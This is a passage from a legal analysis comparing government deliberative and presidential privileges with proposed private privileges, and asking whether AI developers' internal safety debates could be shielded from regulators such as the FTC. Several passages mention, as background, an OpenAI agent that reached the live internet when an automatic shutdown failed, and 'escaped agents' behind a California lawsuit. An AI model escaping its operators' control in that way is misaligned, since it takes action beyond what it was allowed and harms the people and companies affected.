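The Supreme Court reversed that ruling by 7 votes to 2. *SCOTUS Opinion* reports that Justice Amy Coney Barrett stressed that the officials with power to decide had never adopted the drafts, while Justice Stephen Breyer argued in dissent that the drafts' conclusions were final. Under Barrett's opinion, an agency still can't hide its final decision by calling it a draft.

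Breyer's objection has merit, because a draft that persuades another agency to change its plans has had a real effect. Under Barrett's rule, it can stay secret because the plans changed before the draft became final. Suppose an AI developer's staff drafted a finding that a model was too dangerous to release, and managers quietly changed the model before anyone signed the finding. An outsider would learn a lot from that draft about how the company handles danger, but a privilege modeled on *Sierra Club* would protect it from disclosure.

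### Facts, and how to separate them

The deliberative process privilege doesn't protect purely factual material. If a memo contains both facts and advice, the agency must disclose the facts unless doing so would reveal the advice. It would normally have to disclose a test score in a safety memo but could withhold a paragraph arguing that the score is misleading.

In the Espy investigation, the White House claimed that the facts in all 84 documents were too entangled with deliberations to be released separately. The D.C. Circuit read the documents and found that several were wholly factual or had factual sections that were easy to separate. If the agency privilege had been the only one available, those parts would have gone to the grand jury without any showing of need. The court therefore had to decide whether the President's privilege applied, because that privilege covers entire documents,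 including the facts in them. It also covers documents written after a decision, such as a report on how a policy is working.

Wald protected facts near the President because an adviser's questions reveal what the President is thinking about. She admitted that the same is true at every level of government, but argued that intrusion matters more at the top. She also warned that if White House advisers had only the weaker privilege, courts might feel compelled to extend it to facts, and then every agency could withhold more of them.

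### Five factors

When someone in a lawsuit shows a need for privileged agency papers, the judge weighs the competing interests afresh. *In re Sealed Case* quotes five factors from earlier litigation over bank regulators' files:

- how relevant the papers are
- whether the same facts can be proved in some other way
- how serious the lawsuit is
- what part the government plays in it
- the "possibility of future timidity by government employees"

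Suppose a government laboratory, instead of OpenAI, had been training the agent that reached the live internet on September 20, and a company harmed by the agent sued the laboratory for negligence. The staff's messages would be highly relevant to why the run continued for two and a half hours, and the logs would provide other evidence only of the timing. The case for disclosure would be stronger if the damage were serious than if the company had faced a small bill. The government's role would also favor disclosure, because the laboratory would be the defendant rather than a third party. The judge would weigh these factors against the risk that disclosure would lead staff to discuss future incidents by telephone instead of in writing.

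The company would probably get at least some of the messages. But the factors have no set weights, and another judge could worry more that disclosure would make engineers less candid. That flexibility is a problem for a privilege meant to reassure people while they write. In a 1981 case about company lawyers, the Supreme Court said that an uncertain privilege is little better than none. The presidential test requires that the material be important and unavailable elsewhere, which gives an adviser a somewhat better idea of when outsiders will read her memo.

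### When someone suspects misconduct

The two privileges differ most when wrongdoing is suspected. Courts routinely deny the agency privilege when the documents may shed light on government misconduct, because hiding misconduct does not serve honest or effective government. Wald put this more strongly later in her opinion, writing that the privilege "disappears altogether when there is any reason to believe government misconduct occurred."

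If courts treat misconduct as a very heavy factor, the agency can still argue that the papers are irrelevant or the suspicion thin, whereas if misconduct removes the privilege, courts don't balance at all. Taken literally, "any reason to believe" would also let a plaintiff remove the privilege with a plausible accusation, and some trial judges in Washington have since reserved the exception for extreme wrongdoing. An AI access rule that borrowed this exception would have to specify how much evidence of misconduct is enough and what kind, because a fired employee's allegation and a falsified test report shouldn't count the same.

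A President keeps his privilege even when his closest aides are accused of wrongdoing, unless the other side makes a focused showing of need. Judge Wald drew this rule from *Nixon*, where the prosecutor wanted the tapes for the conspiracy trial of former presidential assistants. Chief Justice Burger did not mention the charges against them when he found the prosecutor's showing sufficient.

She also made the practical argument that presidents supervise the executive branch and need frank advice about what an official did to deal with abuses of office. The papers in her case came from such an inquiry, the White House Counsel's review of Espy, a cabinet secretary. If the accusation against him had been enough to force disclosure of the Counsel's files, the next Counsel might have asked fewer questions. This is a fairly strong argument for protecting an internal investigation, but it gives little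 support for protecting whatever is being investigated.

### When the reasons are the case

The agency privilege has another gap, which a court recognized in February 2026 in a dispute over papers from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team that President Trump set up on the first day of his second term. Scholars' and writers' groups had sued over grants that the National Endowment for the Humanities terminated in early April 2025 with DOGE's involvement. The government's list of withheld or redacted material had about 400 entries. After negotiation, 96 documents remained in dispute, and Judge McMahon ordered the government to produce them all in *The Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2026).

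The government had claimed attorney-client privilege for most of them and deliberative process privilege for 16. McMahon relied on a 1998 D.C. Circuit decision for the 16. She explained that courts developed the deliberative process privilege for cases in which an agency's reasoning is a side issue, and that it does not apply when the lawsuit is about the government's intent. The plaintiffs wanted to know whether officials had ended the grants on lawful grounds, so the dispute was about the officials' reasoning.

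She also read the documents in private and found that some weren't deliberative. In one email chain, from nearly three weeks after the terminations, an employee asked whether she needed to send a memo about two applications that the cuts had missed.

McMahon's ruling on the paperwork is hard to fault, but her reasoning about intent could apply very broadly. The 1998 decision gave discrimination claims as examples, and those often depend entirely on motive. McMahon applied it to claims that depended partly on whether the agency had followed "reasoned decisionmaking", which the law requires of nearly every agency action. If such a claim is always enough to defeat the privilege, agencies will be unable to use it in many of the suits where they most want it.

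The narrower version of her rule would suit an AI regulator investigating whether a developer lied about its reasons, because a privilege protecting those reasons would defeat the investigation.

### What a release gives away

A holder can lose a privilege by showing the protected material to an outsider, which lawyers call waiver. Under attorney-client privilege, a client who voluntarily shares one privileged letter may also lose protection for other communications on the same subject. Waiver is narrower for executive privileges, including the deliberative process privilege. An agency that releases a document gives up protection only for what it released.

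In the Espy case, the Independent Counsel argued that by publishing its report, the White House had also given up the privilege for its drafts and notes. The D.C. Circuit disagreed. But the White House had sent Espy's lawyer the typed text of one withheld paper, document 63, so it lost the privilege for that text, though it could still claim it for the handwritten notes on its own copy.

Courts keep waiver of the privilege narrow so that agencies won't withhold every document for fear that releasing one would expose the others. As a result, an agency can release only the memos that make it look good. Private companies now face different waiver rules, but under a rule like this one, a developer could publish an incomplete account of an incident and withhold the rest. An outsider would then need another way to obtain the missing material, such as a showing of need.

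### Who gets which privilege

The presidential privilege extends beyond the President to his immediate White House advisers and to members of their staff with broad and significant responsibility for the advice given to him. It covers what these people write and what they request and receive from others. The privilege could apply to the 84 Espy documents even though none of them had gone to President Clinton.

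The Justice Department later tried to extend the presidential privilege further, to its own pardon staff. Judicial Watch, a conservative watchdog group, had requested papers on the pardons that Clinton granted in his last weeks in office. The department withheld 4,341 pages, and argued that its pardon staff were in effect presidential advisers because advising the President on pardons was their only job. Judge Rogers (2004) rejected the argument in *Judicial Watch, Inc. v. Department of Justice*. The presidential privilege covered only pardon documents that the President or his immediate advisers had "solicited and received". For papers that stayed inside the department, it could claim at most the deliberative process privilege.

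So the protection depends on how close a writer works to the President, even when everyone is working on the same presidential decision.

| | Deliberative process privilege | Presidential communications privilege |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Mainly common law | The Constitution's separation of powers |
| Coverage | Agencies' predecisional advice and debate | Deliberations of the President and close White House advisers, before or after a decision |
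| Facts | The agency must produce them if they are separable | Protected along with the rest of the document |
| Misconduct | Reason to suspect it usually defeats the privilege | The requester must still make a focused showing of need |
| Strength | Gives way under a flexible, case-by-case balance | Gives way to a showing that the evidence is important and unavailable elsewhere |

The difference in source also affects how easily Congress can limit each privilege. In 2016, Congress amended FOIA so that agencies can no longer use the deliberative process privilege to withhold records 25 or more years old. A law that cut back the President's privilege would face closer scrutiny in court.

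### The fight over DOGE's records

A separate lawsuit over DOGE has reached the Supreme Court twice. Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW), another watchdog group, asked for DOGE's records under FOIA, which covers agencies but not White House bodies whose only job is to advise the President. CREW says DOGE wielded power of its own, while the administration says DOGE only gave advice.

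To find out, Judge Christopher Cooper allowed CREW to collect evidence before he ruled. According to SCOTUSblog, CREW had asked for lists of DOGE's employees and of the jobs, contracts and grants it had recommended cutting, and for sworn testimony from its administrator, Amy Gleason. In May 2025, in *In re U.S. DOGE Service*, the D.C. Circuit declined to block Cooper's order. The judges considered the requests modest compared with those in *Cheney* and noted that the government could still object to individual questions on privilege grounds.

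In June 2025, the Supreme Court set that decision aside in *U.S. DOGE Service v. CREW*, with three justices dissenting. The majority held that whether DOGE was an agency could not depend on its "ability to persuade", so CREW could not ask what DOGE had recommended or whether its recommendations were followed. The majority also called for "judicial deference and restraint" over internal executive branch communications. In July, the D.C. Circuit struck out two written questions and five requests for admissions, all about recommendations, and let the rest proceed.

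Solicitor General Sauer (2026), in *Reply Brief for Petitioners*, complained that the appeals court had again disregarded the separation of powers, particularly by allowing Gleason's testimony. He cited two other appeals courts that had recently blocked compelled testimony by senior officials. On October 13, 2026, the justices agreed to hear the case (Kunzelman, 2026, *Supreme Court will hear the Trump administration’s argument that DOGE is exempt*). The two sides disagree on how to frame the question. U.S. DOGE Service (2026) asks whether a court may order "broad discovery" against a presidential advisory body, while CREW (2026) asks whether "narrow discovery" can ever be appropriate.

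The June order protected DOGE's recommendations before any court had ruled on a privilege claim for a particular document. In McMahon's court, where the government relied on ordinary privileges, it lost its claims over all 96 documents. The contrast suggests how much protection the constitutional argument adds, though the cases differ in other ways. Sauer himself pointed out that the grants case concerned particular decisions at one agency, while CREW's requests covered DOGE as a whole.

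### Whose interest it serves

In *Sears* the Supreme Court said the deliberative process privilege exists to prevent harm to the quality of agency decisions. Sparing the author embarrassment is only a means to that end. In court, the agency normally claims the privilege through a senior official, and the employee who wrote a memo can't insist on the privilege if the agency would rather release the memo.

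The public gives up access to drafts and is supposed to get better decisions in return, from officials it can hold to account. Voters can remove a President, Congress can question an agency's head and cut its budget, and people affected by a decision can often challenge it in court. FOIA also requires agencies to disclose final opinions, which is why Sears got the memos explaining decisions not to file.

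The same public interest limits what officials can keep secret. Eight days after ordering the release of the 96 documents, McMahon refused to let the government keep lists of DOGE personnel confidential. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s DOJ Losing Court Fights Over DOGE, Musk Secrecy* reported her holding that people have a right to learn who their government employs and what those employees do.

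## Can a private company claim either privilege?

Both privileges belong to the government. An AI developer that wanted similar protection would have to persuade a court to extend one of them to private companies or create a new one. The University of Pennsylvania, a private institution, tried this in the 1980s, relying on *Nixon* to argue that a regulator must prove a particular need before reading its confidential deliberations. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled against the university.

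### Rosalie Tung's tenure file

In 1985 the university denied tenure, a permanent academic post, to Rosalie Tung, an associate professor at its Wharton business school. She complained to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that investigates discrimination at work. Tung alleged that her department chairman had sexually harassed her and that, after she insisted on a professional relationship, he had written a negative letter to the tenure committee. Most of her department had recommended her. Nobody gave her a reason for the decision, but she discovered that the committee had justified it by saying Wharton was not interested in research on China. She called this a pretext for discrimination based on race, sex and national origin.

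The EEOC subpoenaed her file and the files of five men who she said had been treated better. The university withheld the evaluators' letters, the chairman's letter, the records of the faculty committees' deliberations, and the corresponding documents about the men. It argued that a letter explaining the committee's reasons would be enough. The EEOC answered that it had to check whether an employer's stated reasons were the real ones.

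A regulator and an AI developer could easily have the same dispute. The developer would offer its final decision to release a model and its stated reasons, and the regulator would want the memos to check whether those were the real reasons.

In *University of Pennsylvania v. Equal Employment Opportunity Commission* (1990), the university conceded that the papers were relevant to Tung's charge, but argued that a judge should also have to find a specific need for access before the EEOC could read them. Justice Harry Blackmun, writing for a unanimous Court, rejected that requirement.

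### Why the university lost

Blackmun rejected the argument from *Nixon* in one paragraph. He quoted Chief Justice Burger's remark about candor but pointed out that the privilege in *Nixon* rested on the separation of powers. A university has no comparable place in the Constitution. *Nixon* had left open whether the need for candor could support a privilege by itself, and after Blackmun's opinion a private institution has to assume that it can't.

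The separation of powers can't be the whole explanation, because the deliberative process privilege rests mainly on candor too. Blackmun distinguished that privilege and jury secrecy by their history, which gave them backing that university peer review lacked. Grand juries have met in secret since the 17th century, the secrecy of trial juries' deliberations is also very old, and Congress wrote the deliberative process privilege into FOIA.

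This is the weakest part of the opinion. The agency privilege was recent when Congress adopted it, since Justice Reed's opinion about the aluminum plants came only eight years before FOIA. Blackmun's history does show that Congress had endorsed the agency privilege and not the other, and the rest of his argument relied heavily on Congress.

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans job discrimination, originally exempted universities' academic staff. Congress removed the exemption in 1972, although opponents warned that enforcement would interfere with decisions to hire and promote professors. Title VII also gives the EEOC access to any evidence "relevant to the charge under investigation". Blackmun concluded that Congress had known about the universities' concerns and had chosen relevance as the test anyway, so the university was asking the Court to revisit Congress's choice.

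Title VII also makes it a crime for EEOC staff to publicize what they collect before any formal proceedings begin. Blackmun thought this weakened the university's claim to a privilege. Congress had already considered employers' confidentiality and provided "a modicum of protection", so courts had little reason to add more.

He also agreed with the EEOC that a need test would cause delay. An employer with something to hide could dispute the agency's need for each letter, and a judge would have to resolve every dispute. The Supreme Court ruled at least four years after the university turned Tung down. A developer could replace its models several times in such a period, so a regulator might not get the memos about a model until nobody used it any more.

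Finally, Blackmun could see no limit to the claim. If universities deserved a privilege because they contribute to learning, writers, publishers, musicians and lawyers might deserve one too. Some law firms probably also rely on confidential reviews when they choose partners. An AI developer would argue that it is different because its mistakes could be catastrophic, but airlines and chemical plant operators can make a similar argument. The danger that makes candor valuable also gives the regulator a stronger reason to examine the deliberations.

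The university also argued under the First Amendment that academic freedom includes the right to choose who teaches, that tenure decisions depend on frank evaluations, and that frank evaluations depend on confidentiality. Blackmun called the claimed injury remote and speculative. He observed that taxes also make it harder for a university to hire the professors it wants, and nobody thinks they violate the First Amendment. He also doubted that evaluators would become less frank, since some might respond to possible disclosure by supporting their opinions with specific examples, which would improve their letters.

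Blackmun left open whether the university could black out parts of the papers, such as evaluators' names, before handing them over. A developer could therefore ask to remove engineers' names from safety memos without claiming privilege over the memos' arguments. Blackmun also noted that a subpoena issued in bad faith might raise a constitutional problem.

### What an agency normally has to show

The relevance test in Title VII is one version of a rule that covers most federal investigations. The rule dates from *Oklahoma Press Publishing Co. v. Walling* (1946), in which newspaper publishers refused to give the Labor Department their records on wages and hours. The Supreme Court held that the department could compel them to hand over the records because Congress had authorized the investigation, the records were relevant, and the demand was not excessive. The department did not need probable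 cause to think the publishers had broken the law.

In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had required salt producers to report how they were obeying an earlier order. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a court should enforce such a demand if it is within the agency's authority, is not too indefinite, and seeks reasonably relevant information. He compared an agency to a grand jury, which can investigate on mere suspicion, or "even just because it wants assurance" that nobody is breaking the law.

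*United States v. Powell* (1964) applied similar rules to tax investigators. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) must have a legitimate purpose, the material must be potentially relevant to that purpose, the IRS must not already have the material, and it must have followed its own procedures. The third requirement is the closest the ordinary rule comes to *Nixon*, but it is much weaker, because the IRS only has to check its own files before seeking the material from someone else.

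Under these cases, a regulator with authority over AI safety claims would have little trouble getting the messages that OpenAI's staff exchanged on September 20. The request would be obviously relevant and limited to one incident on one day. If the same regulator asked for every message about safety since the company's founding, OpenAI could object that the demand was too broad, and a judge might well order the regulator to narrow it. But that objection would be about the burden of complying, and the company would get no special protection for messages that contained deliberation.

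These rules don't override established privileges, such as the one for legal advice.

### A President's private papers

Even a President has little more protection than anyone else against a subpoena for private papers. In 2019 the Manhattan District Attorney, Cyrus Vance, subpoenaed financial records from Donald Trump's accounting firm, Mazars USA, for a state grand jury. Trump did not claim executive privilege over them. He argued that a sitting President was immune from such subpoenas, and the federal government argued that the prosecutor should at least have to show a heightened need.

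The Supreme Court rejected both arguments 7–2 in *Trump v. Vance* (2020), according to the ABA Journal's *Supreme Court rules Trump isn't automatically immune from criminal subpoenas*. Although the subpoena had gone to the accountants, Chief Justice John Roberts treated it as a subpoena to the President because the papers belonged to him, according to Lawfare's *Summary*.

According to the Federalist Society, Roberts gave three reasons for refusing a heightened standard. First, Chief Justice Marshall had established in the 1807 Burr case that a President is in nearly the same position as anyone else regarding private papers. Second, Trump had not shown that he needed the extra protection to do his job. Third, without such a need, the public interest in law enforcement favored giving the grand jury full access to evidence. Trump could still object that the subpoena was too broad or that Vance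 had issued it in bad faith.

The seven justices in the 7-to-2 majority disagreed about what need must be shown. Four joined Roberts's opinion in full, while Brett Kavanaugh and Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but would have applied *Nixon*'s "demonstrated, specific need" test. Their position doesn't help a company, because they were concerned about a state prosecutor's power over a sitting President.

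*Trump v. Mazars USA, LLP* (2020) concerned subpoenas from three House committees for financial records of Trump, his family and his businesses. Trump asked the Court to apply the *Nixon* standard. Chief Justice Roberts declined to "transplant that protection root and branch" to private information that no privilege covered, because executive privilege exists to protect deliberations inside the executive branch. He worried that applying the standard outside that setting would seriously impede Congress.

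Roberts then set milder limits. Congress may not use the President's papers if other sources could reasonably supply what it needs, and its subpoena must be no broader than necessary. A developer would like these limits, which look like a weaker version of the *Nixon* test applied to ordinary business records, but he derived them entirely from the rivalry between Congress and the President. He added that when Congress asks anyone else for information it needs to legislate, all citizens have a duty to cooperate.

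### A privilege for self-criticism

Companies have also sought protection that doesn't rely on the President, through a "self-critical analysis" privilege that would cover an organization's candid reviews of its own conduct. This privilege began in the federal trial court in Washington, four years after Judge Robinson defined the agency privilege there.

In *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), a malpractice plaintiff wanted the minutes and reports of a hospital committee that had reviewed a patient's death. The judge found an "overwhelming public interest" in keeping such meetings confidential, because doctors would hesitate to criticize a colleague if a plaintiff could later use their words against him. He ordered that the records stay private except in extraordinary circumstances.

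Other trial judges soon applied the idea in other areas of law. *What's Good for the Goose*, a 1997 law review note, traces it through cases about affirmative action plans, police investigations, securities and defective products. But doubts grew as plaintiffs pointed out how much they needed the records.

For a regulator, the most important case is the D.C. Circuit's *Federal Trade Commission v. TRW, Inc.* (1980). TRW sold reports on people's credit histories. After consumers complained, the FTC began an informal investigation in 1971, and by the fall of 1972 TRW expected a formal complaint. It sent its auditors to its branch offices to check whether the branches were obeying the credit reporting laws. The auditors wrote down the problems they found and suggested solutions, and the branch managers replied with what they would fix. An AI developer's internal audit team might produce similar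 records.

In June 1976 the FTC subpoenaed about 50 categories of documents from TRW. After TRW objected, the FTC dropped 26 categories. TRW then produced more than 30,000 pages but withheld 167 audit reports and responses, claiming a privilege for self-evaluation.

The D.C. Circuit held that no such privilege protects documents from an otherwise valid FTC subpoena, without deciding whether one exists in private lawsuits. It noted that courts had refused, apparently without exception, to apply the privilege against government agencies. The court thought this made sense because the privilege rests on the public interest, and the public also has a strong interest in quick investigations. As an independent reason, it added that Congress had given the FTC access to any documentary evidence of a company under investigation.

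TRW also claimed attorney-client privilege over a study of its computer system that it had commissioned from the Stanford Research Institute, arguing that the study was meant to help its lawyers. It lost that claim too, because it told the court too little about the study to show that the privilege applied. A developer that hires outside evaluators through its lawyers runs the same risk.

The ruling came almost four years after the subpoena, although the FTC itself had waited until May 1979 to go to court. Even without a need test, a determined company can delay a regulator for a long time. This somewhat weakens Blackmun's argument that the test would cause delay, but it also suggests the delay could be much worse if the company had a respectable legal argument about every document.

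### When the reader is a plaintiff

In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises, Inc.* (1992), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, extended the refusal to some private lawsuits. Kevin Dowling, first mate of a cruise ship, badly injured his back when he slipped on the deck. He blamed oil leaking from mooring equipment. The company withheld the minutes of the ship's safety committee, except for heavily redacted excerpts that mentioned the leak. The trial judge allowed this, and a jury found that the company had not been negligent.

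Judge Cynthia Holcomb Hall listed the conditions that courts usually set for the privilege:

- the information comes from a critical self-analysis by the party claiming protection
- the public has a strong interest in preserving the flow of such information
- disclosure would reduce that flow
- the organization expected the document to stay confidential, and kept it so

She did not decide whether the privilege existed, but she held that, if it did, it would not cover voluntary, routine safety reviews carried out before an accident. Companies hold such reviews to avoid lawsuits and protect their reputations, and they would still have those reasons if the reviews might be disclosed. Manufacturers had kept testing their products even after a memo weighing costs against safety exposed Ford to enormous punitive damages. She also saw little point in collecting information about a ship's hazards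 and then keeping it secret. Dowling needed the minutes to learn what the company had known, whether it had thought the leak dangerous, and whether it usually fixed such things promptly, and he got a new trial.

Hall's argument better explains why companies keep holding safety reviews than why people would speak frankly in them, because a committee can meet every month without recording anything useful to a plaintiff.

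She treated investigations after an accident differently, because by then a lawsuit is a real prospect and people have more reason to guard their words. She did not disagree with a 1987 decision that had protected the opinions and recommendations in a railroad's accident report. Under this distinction, an AI developer's debate before a model's release would get no protection because it is a routine safety review, while a later inquiry into why the automatic shutdown failed on September 20 would have a better claim. The messages that staff sent each other during the alarm probably wouldn't fit either category, because they would be part of the event rather than an analysis of it.

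In *Union Pacific Railroad Company v. Mower* (2000), the Ninth Circuit was more skeptical of the privilege for self-critical analysis. Brent Mower had managed occupational illness claims at the railroad and in 1989 had written a study and a position paper for senior management. Years after he left, he offered to testify about them for an injured worker. The company obtained a court order forbidding him to disclose its confidential information to anyone. The Ninth Circuit canceled the order, mainly because the company's agreement with Mower had limited his duty of confidentiality to a period that ended in 1995. In a footnote, it called the claim of self-critical analysis "particularly questionable" and the privilege "novel".

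According to the same footnote, California law does not recognize the privilege. This could matter more to the leading American developers than anything in the federal cases. In federal civil suits, state law governs privilege for claims that rest on state law, and California judges may not create privileges that the legislature has not enacted. California's lawsuit over OpenAI's escaped agents presumably rests on state law. If so, the company can't expect a court in California to protect its internal safety reviews under this privilege.

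### What is left of it

The privilege retains some support in federal trial courts. In *Lund v. City of Rockford* (2017), Magistrate Judge Iain Johnston, of the federal trial court in northern Illinois, called it "moribund" and hoped to end its use for internal police investigations in the state. But in *Block Island Fishing Inc* (2018), the federal trial court in Massachusetts conceded that the privilege was "not yet clearly established" and still applied it to a company's review of a collision. That case was a private dispute about an investigation after an accident, the setting in which Hall had left the most room for the privilege.

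The law firm McGuireWoods took a similar view of the privilege in *New York City's "Peer Review" Privilege and Alligators in the Sewers* (2026), writing that such privileges survive in very narrow areas, mostly medical. It gave the example of a March 2026 ruling in a civil rights suit over a suicide in custody. New York City had withheld a report on the death, claiming a peer review privilege. The judge found that the city had raised the claim too late, and cited many earlier decisions rejecting similar claims.

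Courts disagree about whether the self-critical analysis privilege protects reviews that the law requires. Hall thought it might be unfair to make a company give its opponent a damning assessment that the government had forced it to write. According to Foley & Lardner's *Can the Self-Critical Analysis Privilege Protect Sensitive Company Product Evaluations?*, an airline successfully used a similar argument to keep consultants' safety reports from employees suing over age discrimination. But according to *What's Good for the Goose*, a federal judge in Iowa reasoned in 1993 that a company that must write a report will write it whether or not a court can order its disclosure. If legislators adopt OpenAI's proposal that developers produce safety documentation before continuing a large training run, litigants will be able to make both arguments. The Iowa judge's argument has a weakness, because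 a company can comply with the law and still write a report that admits very little.

Some defendants no longer claim the self-critical analysis privilege, even in the court that created it in *Bredice*. After a mirror fell on a customer in a Nordstrom changing room, the store withheld its incident report only on the ground that staff had prepared it for expected litigation. In *Gavin v. Nordstrom, Inc.* (2026), Chief Judge James Boasberg of that court read the report in private and ordered the store to produce it. The report was a standard company form of the kind that businesses fill in whether or not they expect a lawsuit, and sending it to the legal department afterwards did not change that.

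Institutions that want reliable protection put a lawyer in charge from the start. The San Diego County sheriff's department had a board that reviewed deaths in its jails. Under the department's written policy, the board existed to consult the department's lawyers about incidents that might lead to litigation. When news organizations sought the board's reports on 12 deaths, the Ninth Circuit held in *Greer v. County of San Diego* (2025) that attorney-client privilege protected them. Judge Lucy Koh dissented on this point, noting that some of the reports did not record a lawyer saying anything, or even attending. She thought the county should at least have to release the parts that contained no legal advice.

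California's State Auditor had criticized the board for concentrating on lawsuits instead of prisoners' health. The board didn't review natural deaths, which made up about half of all deaths in custody, partly because they carried little legal risk. The Ninth Circuit quoted this criticism as evidence that the board's main purpose was legal, which supported protecting its reports. If OpenAI reorganized its Safety Advisory Group in the same way, it might gain a privilege over the group's papers, but the group would have to focus more on what the company could be sued for than on what could go wrong.

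### The case for a private privilege

The developers' best argument is that the reasons for protecting candor don't depend on who employs the speaker. Burger defended candor by appealing to human experience, and Blackmun himself was willing to assume that peer review needs confidentiality to work. *What's Good for the Goose* argues that courts should treat the deliberative process privilege and its private counterpart, the self-critical analysis privilege, equally. It calls them twins because both protect opinions but not facts, and both yield to a strong enough need.

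The note's best example is the EEOC. Employers have repeatedly failed to obtain the agency's internal papers about an investigation because the deliberative process privilege protects them. So after reading the University of Pennsylvania's deliberations, the EEOC could refuse to reveal its own deliberations about the university. The note also argues that companies can't rely on a privilege that depends on which judge they get, and may decide not to investigate themselves at all.

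There is a decent reason for the inequality. The public can hold officials to account in other ways, but it cannot vote out a company's managers for hiding an embarrassing memo, and hiding it may save the shareholders a great deal of money. The point about planning is stronger, and San Diego's board is a fair example of the behavior that uncertainty encourages.

A company would also find little support in what *Nixon* says about ordinary citizens' privacy. Burger wrote that the President's expectation of confidentiality has "all the values to which we accord deference for the privacy of all citizens", but he justified the privilege by an additional value, the public's need for blunt advice to Presidents. Citizens generally have no privilege for their diaries or private conversations with friends. Companies have an even weaker claim, because Jackson wrote in *Morton Salt* that corporations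 "can claim no equality with individuals" in their right to privacy.

*Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996) is more useful to developers because the Supreme Court created a privilege that federal law had lacked, six years after rejecting the university's claim. Mary Lu Redmond, an Illinois police officer, had fatally shot a man while on duty, and his family sued her. They wanted the notes from about 50 counseling sessions she had with a clinical social worker after the shooting. The Court held, 7 to 2, that what patients tell a licensed psychotherapist in confidence is privileged.

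Justice John Paul Stevens argued that therapy fails without trust and that the whole public benefits from good mental health care. He thought the courts would lose little evidence to the privilege, because without it, patients who feared exposure would never make the damaging statements. He also relied on the fact that all 50 states and the District of Columbia already had some form of the privilege.

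His point about lost evidence applies quite well to a safety memo. If an engineer won't write down her doubts once she knows that regulators can read them, denying the privilege gives regulators no evidence and deprives the company of a warning. The comparison fails partly because a patient can say nothing, whereas a developer can't coordinate hundreds of people on a training run without writing a lot down. The engineer could still write less frankly, and how often that happens is a question of fact.

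*Jaffee* also differs in whom the privilege protects. The patient holds it and can prevent her therapist from testifying. A corporate privilege would belong to the company, which could waive it whenever that suited management, perhaps to show that an engineer was to blame. Such a privilege would give the engineer little reason to speak freely. *Jaffee* is also an awkward precedent for anyone who wants a qualified privilege like the President's, because Justice Stevens refused to let the protection depend on a judge's later balancing of interests.

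### What a developer would have to prove

Federal judges get their power to create privileges from Rule 501 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. It requires them to follow the common law, interpreted "in the light of reason and experience", unless the Constitution, a federal statute or the Supreme Court's rules provide otherwise. The Supreme Court has called this power flexible but said it is disinclined to use it expansively. A new privilege must serve interests important enough to outweigh the need for evidence, and judges must read it narrowly.

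A developer could fairly easily show that the public benefits when engineers warn their managers about a dangerous model. It would be harder to prove that these warnings depend on confidentiality from regulators in particular. The company would need evidence that its staff write less, or less honestly, when they expect an official to read their work, and that this loss outweighs what investigators would gain from the memos.

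A company would also need broad support in state law, like that in *Jaffee*, where all 50 states recognized some form of psychotherapist privilege. No comparable body of state law protects safety debates at technology companies. The closest analogy is hospital peer review, which nearly every state protects by statute, and even there federal judges often refuse to apply the protection to federal claims.

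The developer would then have to say where the privilege stops. A claim that covered only opinions written before a decision, excluded test results, and made an exception for suspected deception would be much easier to defend than the university's claim. The developer would still have to explain why chemical companies shouldn't get the same privilege.

The most serious obstacle would be a statute. Blackmun was "especially reluctant" to create a privilege where Congress appeared to have weighed the competing concerns without providing one, and the D.C. Circuit had treated the FTC's general powers in much the same way ten years earlier. If a law lets an agency demand relevant records from AI developers and punishes officials who leak them, a judge will probably conclude that the penalty for leaks is the only protection Congress meant to give. A clause preserving existing privileges would not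 help, because this privilege doesn't exist yet. Blackmun told the university that Congress could revise the statute if it disliked the result. A developer that wants regulators to prove a specific need should therefore ask for that test while legislators are still writing the law.

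## What access do regulators and auditors have to AI developers' records today?

The European Union, California and New York have all passed laws on the most capable AI models. None of these laws protects a company's internal debates the way *Nixon* protected the President's, by requiring whoever seeks them to prove a specific need. The main federal investigation in the United States relies on a much older consumer protection statute. Outside auditors still see only what a developer agrees to show them.

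### The FTC's demands

In the summer of 2026, the FTC began investigating two frontier developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, and the evaluator METR, according to *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026).

On October 14 the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which are requests for documents or testimony that a court can enforce. Each was more than 50 pages long. The FTC wanted documents about security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, as well as marketing materials, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026).

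A spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, but the FTC has not published them, so outsiders can't tell whether they explicitly mention internal debates. They probably cover those debates either way, because the FTC normally defines "document" to include drafts and electronic messages, and the messages that staff send during an incident are documents about that incident.

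On October 26 the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. An FTC spokesperson told Curi (2026), the reporter of *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Testimony can fill gaps in the written record. If a company's lawyers persuaded staff to debate safety by phone instead of in writing, investigators could still ask an executive under oath who had wanted to stop a training run.

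Stanciuc (2026) reported in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* that OpenAI promised to "engage constructively" with the agency. No dispute over privilege had become public by early December, but the companies may have withheld some documents. Under FTC rules, a recipient must discuss its objections with the agency's staff before it can petition the commissioners to cancel or narrow a demand. Those discussions are private, although the formal petition is public. A company that withholds documents as privileged must also give the FTC a list of them with its reasons, which outsiders don't normally see. If the two sides can't agree, the FTC has to ask a federal judge to enforce the demand, as it did against TRW.

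The FTC Act lets the agency issue a demand when it has reason to believe the recipient has material "relevant to" unfair or deceptive practices. Congress also wrote a relevance standard into Title VII, the statute under which the University of Pennsylvania had to give the EEOC its peer review files.

Safety deliberations can easily be relevant to an FTC deception case. The FTC expects a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before advertising it. If a developer told customers that a safeguard worked while its own testers doubted it, the testers' memo would help show that the company lacked that basis. But the FTC doesn't have to prove that a company meant to deceive anyone, and test results alone might show that the claim was false. The agency would still get the memo under the relevance standard, but a judge applying the version of the *Nixon* test in *In re Sealed Case*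 might withhold it because other evidence was available.

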